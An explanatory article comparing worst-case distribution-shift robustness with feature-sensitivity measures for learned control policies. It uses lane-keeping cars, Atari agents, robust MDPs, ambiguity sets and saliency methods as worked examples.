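# Worst-case distribution shift and feature sensitivity as two notions of robustness in learned policies

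## Learned policies and two meanings of robustness

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines what a system does next based on what it observes. A chess program's policy picks moves, and a lane-keeping car's policy turns camera images into steering commands. Engineers can write policies by hand, but a learned policy is trained on data or experience. It is usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters.

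People who build or buy such systems use the word "robust" for two properties of a policy. One is that the policy still performs well under the worst change of conditions in some stated range. The other is that its output barely changes when one part of its input changes. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) examines both in agents that play Atari video games, under the names "worst-case distributional shift" and "feature sensitivity". In that study, worst-case shift means a tiny, deliberately harmful change to the image on the screen. In statistics, the term is much broader and can include a new road, a heavier load or different weather.

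### States, observations and return

The usual mathematical setting for a policy is the Markov decision process. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used it in *Learning to Drive in a Day* to teach a small electric car to follow a lane along 250 metres of road. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the car's position, heading and speed. An action is a choice the policy makes, here a steering angle and a target speed. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities don't depend on how the car reached its present state. A reward is a number the policy receives at each step, here the car's forward speed. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

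The return is the total discounted reward that the policy collects over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Kendall and colleagues set γ to 0.9 in their experiments, so a reward ten steps ahead has about a third of the weight of an immediate one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An episode ended when the safety driver had to take over. Ignoring the discount, the return is therefore roughly the distance the car travels before that happens. This distance depends on the road as much as on the policy, so the same network would get a lower return on ice.

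A policy usually receives an observation rather than the state itself. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) writes the link between the two as p(o | s), the probability of observation o when the true state is s. For example, moving a car's camera changes the image even when the car is in the same place on the same road. Kendall and colleagues gave their policy one camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle, and found this close enough to the state for a simple task. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, gave theirs the last two seconds of video. Their policy steers production cars through openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai.

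### Training and deployment

There are two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions with a high expected return more likely. Kendall and colleagues' network began with random parameters. It drove until the safety driver intervened, with random noise added to its actions so that it would try different things. The algorithm then updated the network while the driver put the car back in the lane. The network needed only a handful of these episodes to learn the task.

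A policy can learn by imitation, without a reward. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016) collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network to produce steering commands close to the drivers'. People mostly stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of returning to it, and a car trained only on them slowly drifts off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images shifted and rotated to look as if the car were out of place, each with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car then steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

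A policy can imitate human driving closely and still drive badly. Goff and colleagues trained one policy only on recorded human driving and two others in simulators, where the policy had to deal with the results of its own steering. On held-out recordings, the imitator predicted the human path most accurately, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. In a driving simulator, it passed 5 of 24 tests of whether the car settles into a sensible position in its lane, while both of the others passed all 24. A score for a policy's outputs on recorded images is therefore a poor substitute for its return. The two meanings of robustness differ in the same way, since feature sensitivity concerns a policy's outputs and worst-case distribution shift concerns its return.

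After training, engineers normally freeze the policy's parameters and install a copy in the vehicle. The policy is then a fixed function, so the same observation always leads to the same action, or to the same probabilities over actions. But the conditions in which it operates can still change. The *Limitations* page of the openpilot documentation lists many things that can impair lane centring, including slippery roads, a trailer, strong cross-wind, worn lane markings, tunnels and an incorrectly mounted device. Any such difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is a distribution shift.

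### What counts as a feature

A feature is one part of the input, but researchers differ on what counts as a part. In work with images, it is often a single pixel. Korkmaz sets the pixels of a game screen to zero one at a time and records how much the network's estimate of future reward drops. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies Atari policies that take four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels as input, which makes 28,224 such features.

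A feature can also be a measured quantity with a physical unit. According to the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), some lane-keeping studies give the policy the car's true sideways position and angle in the lane, while others give it the image from a front camera. Although the task is the same and the reward nearly always includes the distance from the centre line, a change in one feature might be a shift of ten centimetres to the left in one study and a change to a single grey pixel in another.

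"Feature" can also mean a meaningful attribute of the whole scene, such as brightness or camera angle, that no single pixel value captures. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) deals with robots whose cameras can't be placed exactly where they were during training, and proposes giving the policy the camera's position and orientation as an additional input. The attribute then becomes a measured quantity. Without that input, camera position and orientation affect the policy only through the pixels, and they affect nearly all of the pixels at once. In an image 640 pixels wide that covers a 60-degree view, turning the camera by two degrees moves the middle of the scene by about 19 pixels. A test that changes one pixel at a time therefore gives only weak evidence of how the policy would respond to a camera turn.

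### Ordinary and adversarial training

Reinforcement learning and imitation, as described so far, are both ordinary training, which the papers call "vanilla" training. The policy learns from whatever images and situations come up, perhaps with random variation added. Bojarski and colleagues drew their shifts and rotations at random, so their training was ordinary too.

Adversarial training grew out of the discovery that tiny changes to its input can make a frozen policy perform much worse. Huang and colleagues took policies that already played four Atari games well and altered the images they received. For each pixel, they worked out which direction of change would most weaken the network's preference for its top-ranked action, then moved every pixel a very small step that way. In many cases, steps of 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, cut the return by half or more, though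 an ordinary image file cannot store a difference that small. As a defence, Huang and colleagues suggested including such altered images in training. Adversarial training does this, or adds a penalty when a small harmful change would alter the policy's output.

Korkmaz cites earlier findings that adversarially trained models tend to be less accurate on normal inputs and learn worse policies, and that they may perform worse under kinds of shift other than the small perturbations used in training. If that last finding holds generally, making a policy steadier against tiny changes can make it less robust to the larger ones on openpilot's list.

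### Two questions about a knocked camera

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that robustness always relates a target, which should stay stable, to a modifier, which changes. One must also specify how far the modifier may change and how much the target may move. Both notions of robustness in a learned policy fit this scheme. Worst-case distribution shift concerns how badly the policy can do if conditions change within some set, so the target is the return and the modifier is the environment. Feature sensitivity concerns how much the policy's output moves if one input changes, so the target is the output and the modifier is a feature.

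Suppose somebody scraping ice off the windscreen of a lane-keeping car knocks its single front camera two degrees to the right. That is a large shift. *MambaFusion* (2026), a study of object detection for vehicles, uses two degrees as its severe test and treats half a degree as a realistic amount of drift from heat, vibration and stress on the mounting. Even half a degree can matter. FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* (2018) describes a Honda Civic whose lane-departure warning went off while the car seemed to be in the middle of its lane. Its camera was out by 0.4 degrees on one side and 0.6 on the other, though the tester had met no such problem with twelve other windscreens. Small angles matter because the sideways error grows with distance. *CaLiV* (2025), a paper on sensor calibration, puts the error from a single degree at nearly two metres at a range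 of 100 metres.

Suppose also that the policy amounts to steering along the arc that leads to the middle of the lane 30 metres ahead. With the camera two degrees off, that point appears about 1.05 metres too far to the left.

We can answer the sensitivity question by comparing the policy's output before and after the knock while the car stays where it is. This requires only two images and the network, with no driving. On a straight road, the output changes from "no turn" to a left-hand arc with a radius of about 430 metres, which is a gentle bend. A knock of half a degree would change the curvature by a quarter as much.

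Answering the worst-case question requires letting the car drive. It drifts left, which moves the middle of the lane back to the right in the image, until the steering command returns to zero with the car about a metre left of centre. A 1.8-metre-wide car has 85 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so its wheels end up about 20 centimetres over the line, though a 4.5-metre lane would still hold it. Bojarski and colleagues counted a human intervention in their simulator whenever the car was more than a metre off centre. By that rule, the drive ends within a hundred metres, so a return that measures distance before intervention falls sharply. After a knock of only half a degree, the car settles 26 centimetres off centre and the return hardly falls.

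The policy is the same function in every case, and its output changes by the same amount per degree whether the knock is small or large and whether the lane is wide or narrow. Its worst-case return is good if the set of worlds contains only knocks of up to half a degree, and bad if the set extends to knocks of two degrees on a narrow road. Worst-case robustness therefore concerns the policy's return over a set of worlds, while sensitivity concerns the policy as a function from observations to actions.

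What belongs in the set depends on the whole vehicle, because some cars correct for the camera's angle before it can cause harm. According to a Tesla service manual (2023), after a technician adjusts the camera, the car recalibrates itself over up to 100 miles of manual driving, and Autopilot features are unavailable until it finishes.

Published tests of camera angle do not always measure return. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) describes a new camera position as a shift in the distribution of input images, and compares the paths that driving models plan with the paths that human drivers took in recordings. For the World4Drive model, the average error was 0.48 metres with the original camera, 0.83 metres with the camera pitched by 5 degrees one way and 0.64 metres with it pitched by 10 degrees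 the other way. The planned path must therefore have moved by at least 0.35 metres on average in the 5-degree case. These figures describe only the model's output, because no car followed the planned paths. The larger tilt increased the error less, so testing only the extremes of a range can miss the worst case.

People confuse the two questions because the experiments look alike. In both, researchers perturb an input, record what happens and report the results as "robustness". Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey that summarises 380 papers, call the notion "ill-defined", and one definition they quote combines insensitivity with little loss of performance. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, counts adversarial attacks as synthetic distribution shifts. This is defensible, because an altered image is a kind of changed condition, but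 it can lead readers to mistake a result about invisible pixel changes for one about physical changes such as trailers and cross-winds. Wibowo and colleagues reject that inference because a policy that withstands changes in what it observes may still fail when the world responds differently to its actions.

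## Robustness as performance under the worst shift

Before anyone can work out how badly a policy might do, they have to decide which changes count. The shift set is the collection of conditions under consideration, for example every camera angle within half a degree of the correct one, or every road surface from dry to icy. The literature usually calls it an uncertainty set or an ambiguity set. If J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under conditions P, its worst-case return over a shift set U is

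J_worst(π) = the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in U

and the most robust policy is the one for which this minimum is highest. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, call the calculation of the minimum robust evaluation and the search for the best policy robust learning.

Suppose one lane-keeping policy drives an average of 100 kilometres between interventions on dry roads, 80 on wet roads and 5 on ice, while a more cautious policy manages 60, 55 and 40. If the shift set contains only dry and wet roads, the first policy is more robust because its worst average is 80 kilometres, compared with 55 for the cautious policy. Adding ice to the set makes the cautious policy more robust, with a worst average of 40 kilometres compared with 5, although it still does worse on dry and wet roads.

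If the set contains the conditions that the policy actually meets, the policy's expected return there is at least the worst-case return, as Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*. This guarantee does not extend to conditions outside the set, and enlarging the set can lower the worst-case return but never raise it. The worst-case return is also an average over drives under the same conditions, so a single unlucky drive can have a lower return.

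### Robust Markov decision processes

This view of robustness is older than deep learning. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, note that the best policy for a Markov decision process can depend heavily on the transition probabilities, which people often estimate poorly. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) replaces the single estimate for each state s and action a with a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. An imaginary opponent then picks the distribution that is worst for the policy.

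The best return that a policy can guarantee from state s, written V(s), then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

The only difference from the ordinary equation for an optimal policy is the "min". To solve it, one starts with a guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats until the values converge.

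This works if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the opponent's choice for one state and action does not limit its choice for any other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, proves that with rectangular sets there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The problem is much harder when the set is not rectangular.

Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic, though. For example, a road has two bends, and one of them is wet, but nobody knows which. A car gets round a wet bend with probability 0.7 and a dry one with probability 0.9, so it gets round both with probability 0.63 whichever bend is wet. A rectangular set lets the opponent choose the condition of each bend separately. The opponent makes both wet, so the calculated worst case falls to 0.49, even though only one bend on the actual road is wet.

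One can also derive the set from data. A separate paper with the same title, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a history of observations to construct a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. This protects against errors in estimating a fixed environment, but not against changes after data collection ends, such as somebody hitching a trailer to the car.

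### Where a shift can enter

In these models only the transition probabilities vary. But a knocked camera leaves them alone, since the car still responds to the steering wheel as before. Wibowo and colleagues provide a fuller list by splitting one step of interaction into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

For a car, the initial-state distribution p(s) includes the road it starts on, and the observation mechanism p(o | s) includes the camera. The policy implementation p(a | s, o) can change without retraining, for example when engineers round the network's parameters to fit a cheaper chip. Ice and trailers change the transition dynamics p(s′ | s, a). The reward mechanism p(r | s, a, s′) changes if the operator scores driving differently.

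The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues treat weather that stays fixed for a whole episode as part of the initial state, and moving lights as part of the transition dynamics.

Some shifts don't show up in the policy's observations. For example, an agent might start on the left with probability 0.7, with a camera that shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so checking the incoming images wouldn't reveal the shift until the agent moved.

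Wibowo and colleagues then compare training methods under shifts in different components and find that the ranking changes. Some of the evidence comes from RL-ViGen, an existing benchmark that tests frozen image-based policies under new conditions. With a simulated robot hand, the methods SGQN and PIE-G succeed in about 89% and 86% of attempts under training conditions. PIE-G leads by 60% to 32% after a severe change of colours, which counts as an initial-state shift, but SGQN leads by 51% to 16% after a severe change of camera view. The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published graphs, but the reversal is clear from the benchmark's own scores.

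Even two shifts in the same component can have very different effects. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training, 98 under mildly different weather, and 3.3 on new road layouts. The weather and road layout changes both count as initial-state shifts.

Wibowo and colleagues compared all five components in their own experiment on a 30-by-30 grid, where an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They trained the agent with three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, changed one component after 250 episodes, and let learning continue for another 150. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines success after the change with speed of recovery.

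| Component | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Agent starts on the right side, not the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | View displaced by one cell in each direction | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | Scores for the possible actions rounded | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition | Obstacles begin to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | Smaller prizes and penalties, costlier moves | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

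Moving obstacles are the change that DQN handles best and PPO handles worst. With a displaced view, PPO scores higher than DQN. These results are averages over only five runs, and Wibowo and colleagues caution that the runs vary widely and that several of the gaps are small by comparison. The agents also kept learning after the change, which a frozen policy in a car can't do, so the robot-hand results are better evidence about frozen policies.

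Published claims of robustness tend to cover only part of this list. None of the eleven studies that Wibowo and colleagues classify tests a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. They chose the studies as illustrations, so this doesn't show how common such tests are in the field.

### Reweighting situations and moving them

A realistic shift set can contain infinitely many distributions, so researchers often define it as a ball, meaning every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. The ball's contents depend on how they measure distance.

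One option is a divergence, which compares how probable each situation is under the two distributions. The best-known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a changed distribution Q from the training distribution P:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [ Q(x) / P(x) ]

The KL divergence of a shifted distribution Q from the training distribution P is infinite if Q gives any probability to a situation that has none under P. A KL ball around P therefore contains only reweightings of situations that could already occur in training. For example, heavy rain can become more frequent within the ball, but it can't become heavier than P allows.

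The alternative is to measure how far probability has to move. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with slightly heavier rain than any in training. But somebody has to choose how to measure the distance between any two situations. Two images from cameras two degrees apart are close together if we measure the angle, but may be far apart if we add up the differences between pixels.

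For example, suppose that in training an observation x is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and the policy's loss is 10x². Loss is the opposite of return, so the worst case is the highest average loss. The average loss in training is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.

If we reweight by shifting 0.1 of the probability from 0 to 1, the probability of 1 doubles to 0.2 and the average loss rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. If we instead keep the probabilities and move each observation by up to 0.1, the average loss is highest when 0 moves to 0.1 and 1 moves to 1.1. The average loss is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 12.1 = 1.30.

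The first 0.1 is an amount of probability and the second is a distance, so comparing them doesn't show that reweighting is the harsher test. The two sets also contain different distributions, because reweighting can't produce an observation of 1.1 and moving an observation by 0.1 can't turn a 0 into a 1.

The worst-case loss also depends on how we limit the movement. In the calculation above, no observation could move more than 0.1. Wasserstein balls usually limit an average over the whole distribution, which lets some observations move much further than others. If the root-mean-square movement can be at most 0.1, the worst choice is to leave the zeros where they are and move the 1 to about 1.32, for an average loss of 1.73. If the limit applies to the plain average, the average loss can be arbitrarily large. Moving 0.01 of the probability from 1 to 11 reaches the limit and raises the average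 loss to 13, and moving a smaller share of the probability a greater distance raises it more.

### The narrow meaning in the Atari studies

The Atari studies use the strictest of these limits, under which every image may change, but none by more than a fixed distance. The calculation is the same one that gave 1.30, with 28,224 pixel values instead of a single number. The allowed shifts form the extreme case of a Wasserstein ball, with the limit applied to the largest movement instead of the average.

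Korkmaz gives the full name as "worst-case ℓp-norm bounded distributional shift". An ℓp norm combines the changes in all the pixels into one distance, for instance by taking the largest change to any pixel. The later *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) shortens this to "worst-case distributional shift in the input", omitting the bound.

Of the five components, only the observation mechanism changes, and only within a tiny distance. The game starts the same way, follows the same rules and awards the same points. Even a knocked camera is normally outside the set, because it changes many pixels by far more than the limit. But the attacker can choose a new change for every image, whereas a knocked camera stays at the same angle. The set therefore leaves out most natural shifts and includes many patterns that no camera fault would produce.

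Adversarial training on such changes is still a form of robust learning. Singh and colleagues note that it amounts to optimizing worst-case performance over a Wasserstein set. They also cite evidence that the resulting robustness transfers poorly to real-world shifts, and even to small perturbations measured with a different ℓp norm.

### Who chooses the set?

The main objection to worst-case robustness is that the result depends on which set of conditions someone chose. A set that is too small misses conditions the policy will face, while one that is too large makes the policy overly cautious because it guards against conditions it won't face. Avery and colleagues complain that the usual balls contain impossible conditions, such as people with negative ages, and lead to overly conservative policies. Singh and colleagues worry that overly pessimistic estimates will cause people to reject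 useful policies.

In one set of real loan records, only 4 of the 28 features shifted between the period before 2006 and the period after. Optimizing for the worst case over a ball that lets all 28 shift together therefore protects against many shifts that did not occur.

One reply is to name the changes that could plausibly occur and hold everything else fixed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, did this for a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. They were concerned about hospitals that order a certain laboratory test more or less often. Their method searches the existing records for the group of patients on which the model does worst, but the group must have the same mix of ages and illnesses as the hospital as a whole, so that only the pattern of testing can differ.

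They checked the result against a real shift. Their first hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients and a second hospital for 23%. In the first hospital's records, the worst-case group with a 23% testing rate made up 39% of patients. The model's accuracy on that group was roughly the same as its accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one pair of hospitals with similar patients. A worst-case estimate also only needs to be no higher than the real accuracy, so the method does not guarantee such a close match.

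Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that it is hard to know what group size is plausible. In their simulation of the testing problem, the worst group of any size below 27% corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They prefer to set explicit limits on a few parameters. Doctors in the simulation test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, and a single parameter raises or lowers both rates together. Within the chosen limits, the rate can range from about 5% to 73% for healthy patients and from 27% to 95% for sick patients, who always remain more likely to be tested.

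Thams and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters controlling how often features such as baldness and lipstick appear in different groups. In a typical run, the worst small shift cut accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size did. Among other changes, it raised the rate of baldness in older women from 5% to 11%. A developer can judge whether such a change in features is likely, which is hard to do with a KL radius.

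The sepsis and face models only make predictions, but the same approach works for policies. Singh and colleagues ask an expert which features may shift and calculate a policy's worst-case return when only those features shift. Avery and colleagues build their set of possible shifts from equations for how the variables affect one another, and fit the equations to different parts of the training data to see how much the coefficients vary. For one-step decisions, they report more accurate evaluations than with the usual balls, especially under large shifts. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) assume that a new environment can change the circumstances of a decision but not the rule that links circumstances and action to reward. With further assumptions, they prove that a suitable policy also works in environments absent from training.

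A worst-case evaluation depends on choosing the right set of shifts. Thams and colleagues warn that if the set omits an important one, the worst-case figure will be too optimistic and create false confidence.

A different reply is to report how large a shift the policy can survive, so that nobody has to fix the size of the set in advance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as the smallest shift that pushes its average cost up to a chosen threshold y:

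I(y) = the minimum of D(Q‖P) over all Q with average cost of at least y

They argue that engineers can name a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible KL radius. In the example with observations of 0 and 1, the average loss reaches 2.0 at a KL divergence of 0.044 and 5.0 at 0.51. A second system also has an average loss of 1.0, so the two would score the same on an ordinary test, but its losses follow an exponential distribution, with many moderate losses instead of a few large ones. Doubling its average loss takes a divergence of 0.31, about seven times as much as for the first system.

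Namkoong and colleagues show that such hidden differences occur in practice. They trained two standard models on data from 2015 to predict whether people were using healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from that year, but their accuracies diverged sharply in later years.

Estimating the stability measure takes much more data at high thresholds, which depend on rare, high-loss outcomes. The measure also covers only reweighting, because it uses KL divergence. In the 0-and-1 example, no reweighting can raise the average loss above 10, so the measure is infinite for any higher threshold, even though an observation of 1.1 would produce a loss of 12.1. Namkoong and colleagues reply that this seldom matters in practice, because one can usually model losses as having a long tail.

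We can also report the smallest harmful shift in ordinary units if we first specify what is changing. In a 3.5-metre lane, the wheels of the car with the knocked camera reach the line when the camera is about 1.6 degrees off. An engineer can compare that with the realistic drift of half a degree. The figure applies only to camera angle in a lane of that width, and ice or a trailer would need a separate test.

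## Robustness as low sensitivity to individual features

Feature sensitivity usually depends only on the policy, whereas the 1.6-degree limit for the knocked camera also depends on the car and the lane. Researchers measure feature sensitivity in several ways, which can rank the same features differently. In the formulas, x is the policy's input, with features x₁ to xₙ, and f(x) is its output.

### Four measures

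Suppose a lane-keeping policy has only two inputs: the car's distance y (in metres) to the left of the lane centre and its angle θ (in degrees) to the lane. The policy sets the steering angle, also in degrees, to f = −2y − θ.

The simplest measure is the partial derivative, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes. Here it is −2 for the position and −1 for the angle. These rates are the same for every input because the formula is linear. In a neural network they vary between inputs, and the derivative describes only a small neighbourhood of each input, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

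To measure the effect of a larger change, we can remove a feature, which in practice means replacing its value with some other value rᵢ:

Δᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

If the car is 0.3 metres left of centre, replacing its position with 0 changes the steering angle by 0.6 degrees.

A Sobol index covers many inputs at once. It is the share of the output's variance that comes from feature i on its own:

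Sᵢ = Var( E[f | xᵢ] ) / Var(f)

Here E[f | xᵢ] is the average output when feature i has a given value and the others vary. Suppose that on an ordinary drive the standard deviation is 0.2 metres for the position and 1 degree for the angle, and the two vary independently. The variance of the steering angle is then 2² × 0.2² + 1² × 1² = 1.16, of which the position contributes 0.16, or 14%. If cross-winds raise the position's standard deviation to 0.5 metres, its share rises to 50%. A distribution shift can therefore change a Sobol index even when the policy stays the same.

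The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It limits the effect of changes in all directions, including those in which many features change together. For the steering policy, L = √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24.

An image policy can have a tiny sensitivity score for every single pixel and still be vulnerable to small changes across all of them. Suppose a policy's output is a weighted sum of the 28,224 pixel values in an Atari input, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) moves the output by 0.01, but moving every pixel by just 0.001 in the most harmful direction moves it by 0.28. The attacks of Huang and colleagues work this way. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) looks for such directions by finding the small step that most favours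 some other action over the policy's original choice.

The four measures also differ in what they require:

| Measure | Needs | Cost for a policy with 28,224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative | The network's parameters | One forward and one backward pass per image |
| Removal | A way to run the policy, and a replacement value | 28,225 runs per image |
| Sobol index | A way to run the policy, and a distribution of inputs | About 28 million runs with a standard method and 1,000 samples |
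| Lipschitz constant | The network's parameters | NP-hard to compute exactly in general; quick upper bounds are often far too high |

Researchers can reduce the computation that removal requires by testing fewer places. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) test every fifth pixel in each direction, which cuts the number of tests on an 80-by-80 image from 6,400 to 256.

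### Action, value estimate and return

In all these measures, the output f could be the policy's action, its own estimate of future return (the value estimate), or the return it actually collects. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives examples in which these three choices give different results.

In one example, a vehicle turns left at a junction if it detects a road sign and right if it doesn't. Both routes are equally short, so the sign determines the vehicle's action without affecting its return.

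In another example, an agent on a small grid should always move north. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first row and 9 from the second. If we hide the row from an agent in the first row, its value estimate changes from 8 to 8.5, the average of the two, but it still moves north and collects 8.

The value estimate can also stay the same while the policy's other outputs change. In noughts and crosses, an optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is 0 for every position in these games, and no square affects it. But its choice of move still depends on the squares, because it must see that the opponent has two marks in a line to block the third.

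Measuring the effect on return takes more work because it requires running the policy in its environment. The method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hides a feature in one state and lets the policy act normally everywhere else, which is a much milder test than losing a sensor for a whole drive.

Korkmaz points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2022) that a changed action is not necessarily a worse one. That paper calls a direction highly sensitive only if a small step along it greatly reduces the return while a random step of the same size does not. Sensitivity defined this way also depends on the environment, which brings it much closer to worst-case performance. Korkmaz's 2021 study instead measured sensitivity with KMAP, which is based on value estimates, and HMAP, which is based on action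 probabilities.

Trained networks show the same difference. Greydanus and colleagues scored the action and the value estimate separately and found that they generally depend on very different parts of the screen. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the action came to depend on the ball and paddle, while the value estimate depended on a top corner, where the ball can tunnel through the wall of bricks. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) also computes separate derivatives for the two outputs.

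Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five removal methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Four regularly highlighted the on-screen score, which is a good guide to how well the game is going. The fifth, SARFA, isolates the effect of a removal on the chosen action, and it didn't highlight the score in any of the results they inspected.

### Replacement values, units and saturation

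Nobody can show a network a missing pixel, only a different one. A black pixel works as a deletion if the background is black, as in many Atari games. On a bright road, it is a dark spot that may be unlike anything in training. Greydanus and colleagues object that a patch of constant colour adds edges and colour of its own, and that a grey square might even make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They blur a small region instead:

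I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A

I is the original image, A is a blurred copy, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it. The sensitivity score is half the squared change in the network's raw action scores. For example, blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without removing the ball.

The choice of what replaces hidden pixels can decide the result. Huber and colleagues tested each method by covering the whole screen and then uncovering pixels in order of supposed importance. If the order is right, the network's output should recover quickly. On Pac-Man, a method that hides patches in black scored 3.08 when the test also covered the screen in black, compared with 0.53 for a random order. When the test used random noise instead, the method scored 0.54, below the 0.85 for a random order. Changing the patches to grey raised the score to 2.98 on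 the noise test but lowered it to about the random level on the black test. The scores vary widely between game states, but most of the tests showed the same dependence on the replacement.

Derivatives and Lipschitz constants depend on the units of the features. If we measure the car's position in centimetres instead of metres, the derivative with respect to position changes from −2 to −0.02, and position becomes the less sensitive feature instead of the more sensitive one. The Lipschitz constant falls from 2.24 to just over 1, even though the car steers exactly as before. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's usual variation removes this dependence on units, but the result then depends on the conditions, as a Sobol index does.

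A derivative can also be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a policy sets the brakes to 10/d, up to a maximum of 1, where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres. At 5 metres the brakes are fully on, and moving the obstacle slightly makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. Engineers call this saturation. Distance still matters to the policy, because at 100 metres the braking would be only 0.1.

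The method of integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up the derivatives on the way from a baseline x̄ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 100 metres, the result is 0.9, the full difference in braking. But someone has to choose the baseline, so this method has the replacement problem too.

### Two sensors and one brake

Suppose a policy brakes if either of two sensors, A and B, reports an obstacle. If 1 stands for a report and 0 for none, the output is the larger of A and B. There is a lorry ahead, and both sensors report it.

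| Reports the policy receives | Output |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 (brakes) |
| Only A | 1 (brakes) |
| Only B | 1 (brakes) |
| Neither | 0 (hits the lorry) |

Removing either report changes nothing, so each sensor gets a removal score of zero, even though removing both causes failure. Derivatives have the same problem, because if we write the rule as min(A + B, 1), both derivatives are also zero.

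Sensor A would also get a score of zero if the policy ignored it and used only B. The difference matters for safety because a policy that ignores A has no backup when B fails. We can tell the two policies apart only by removing B and then testing A.

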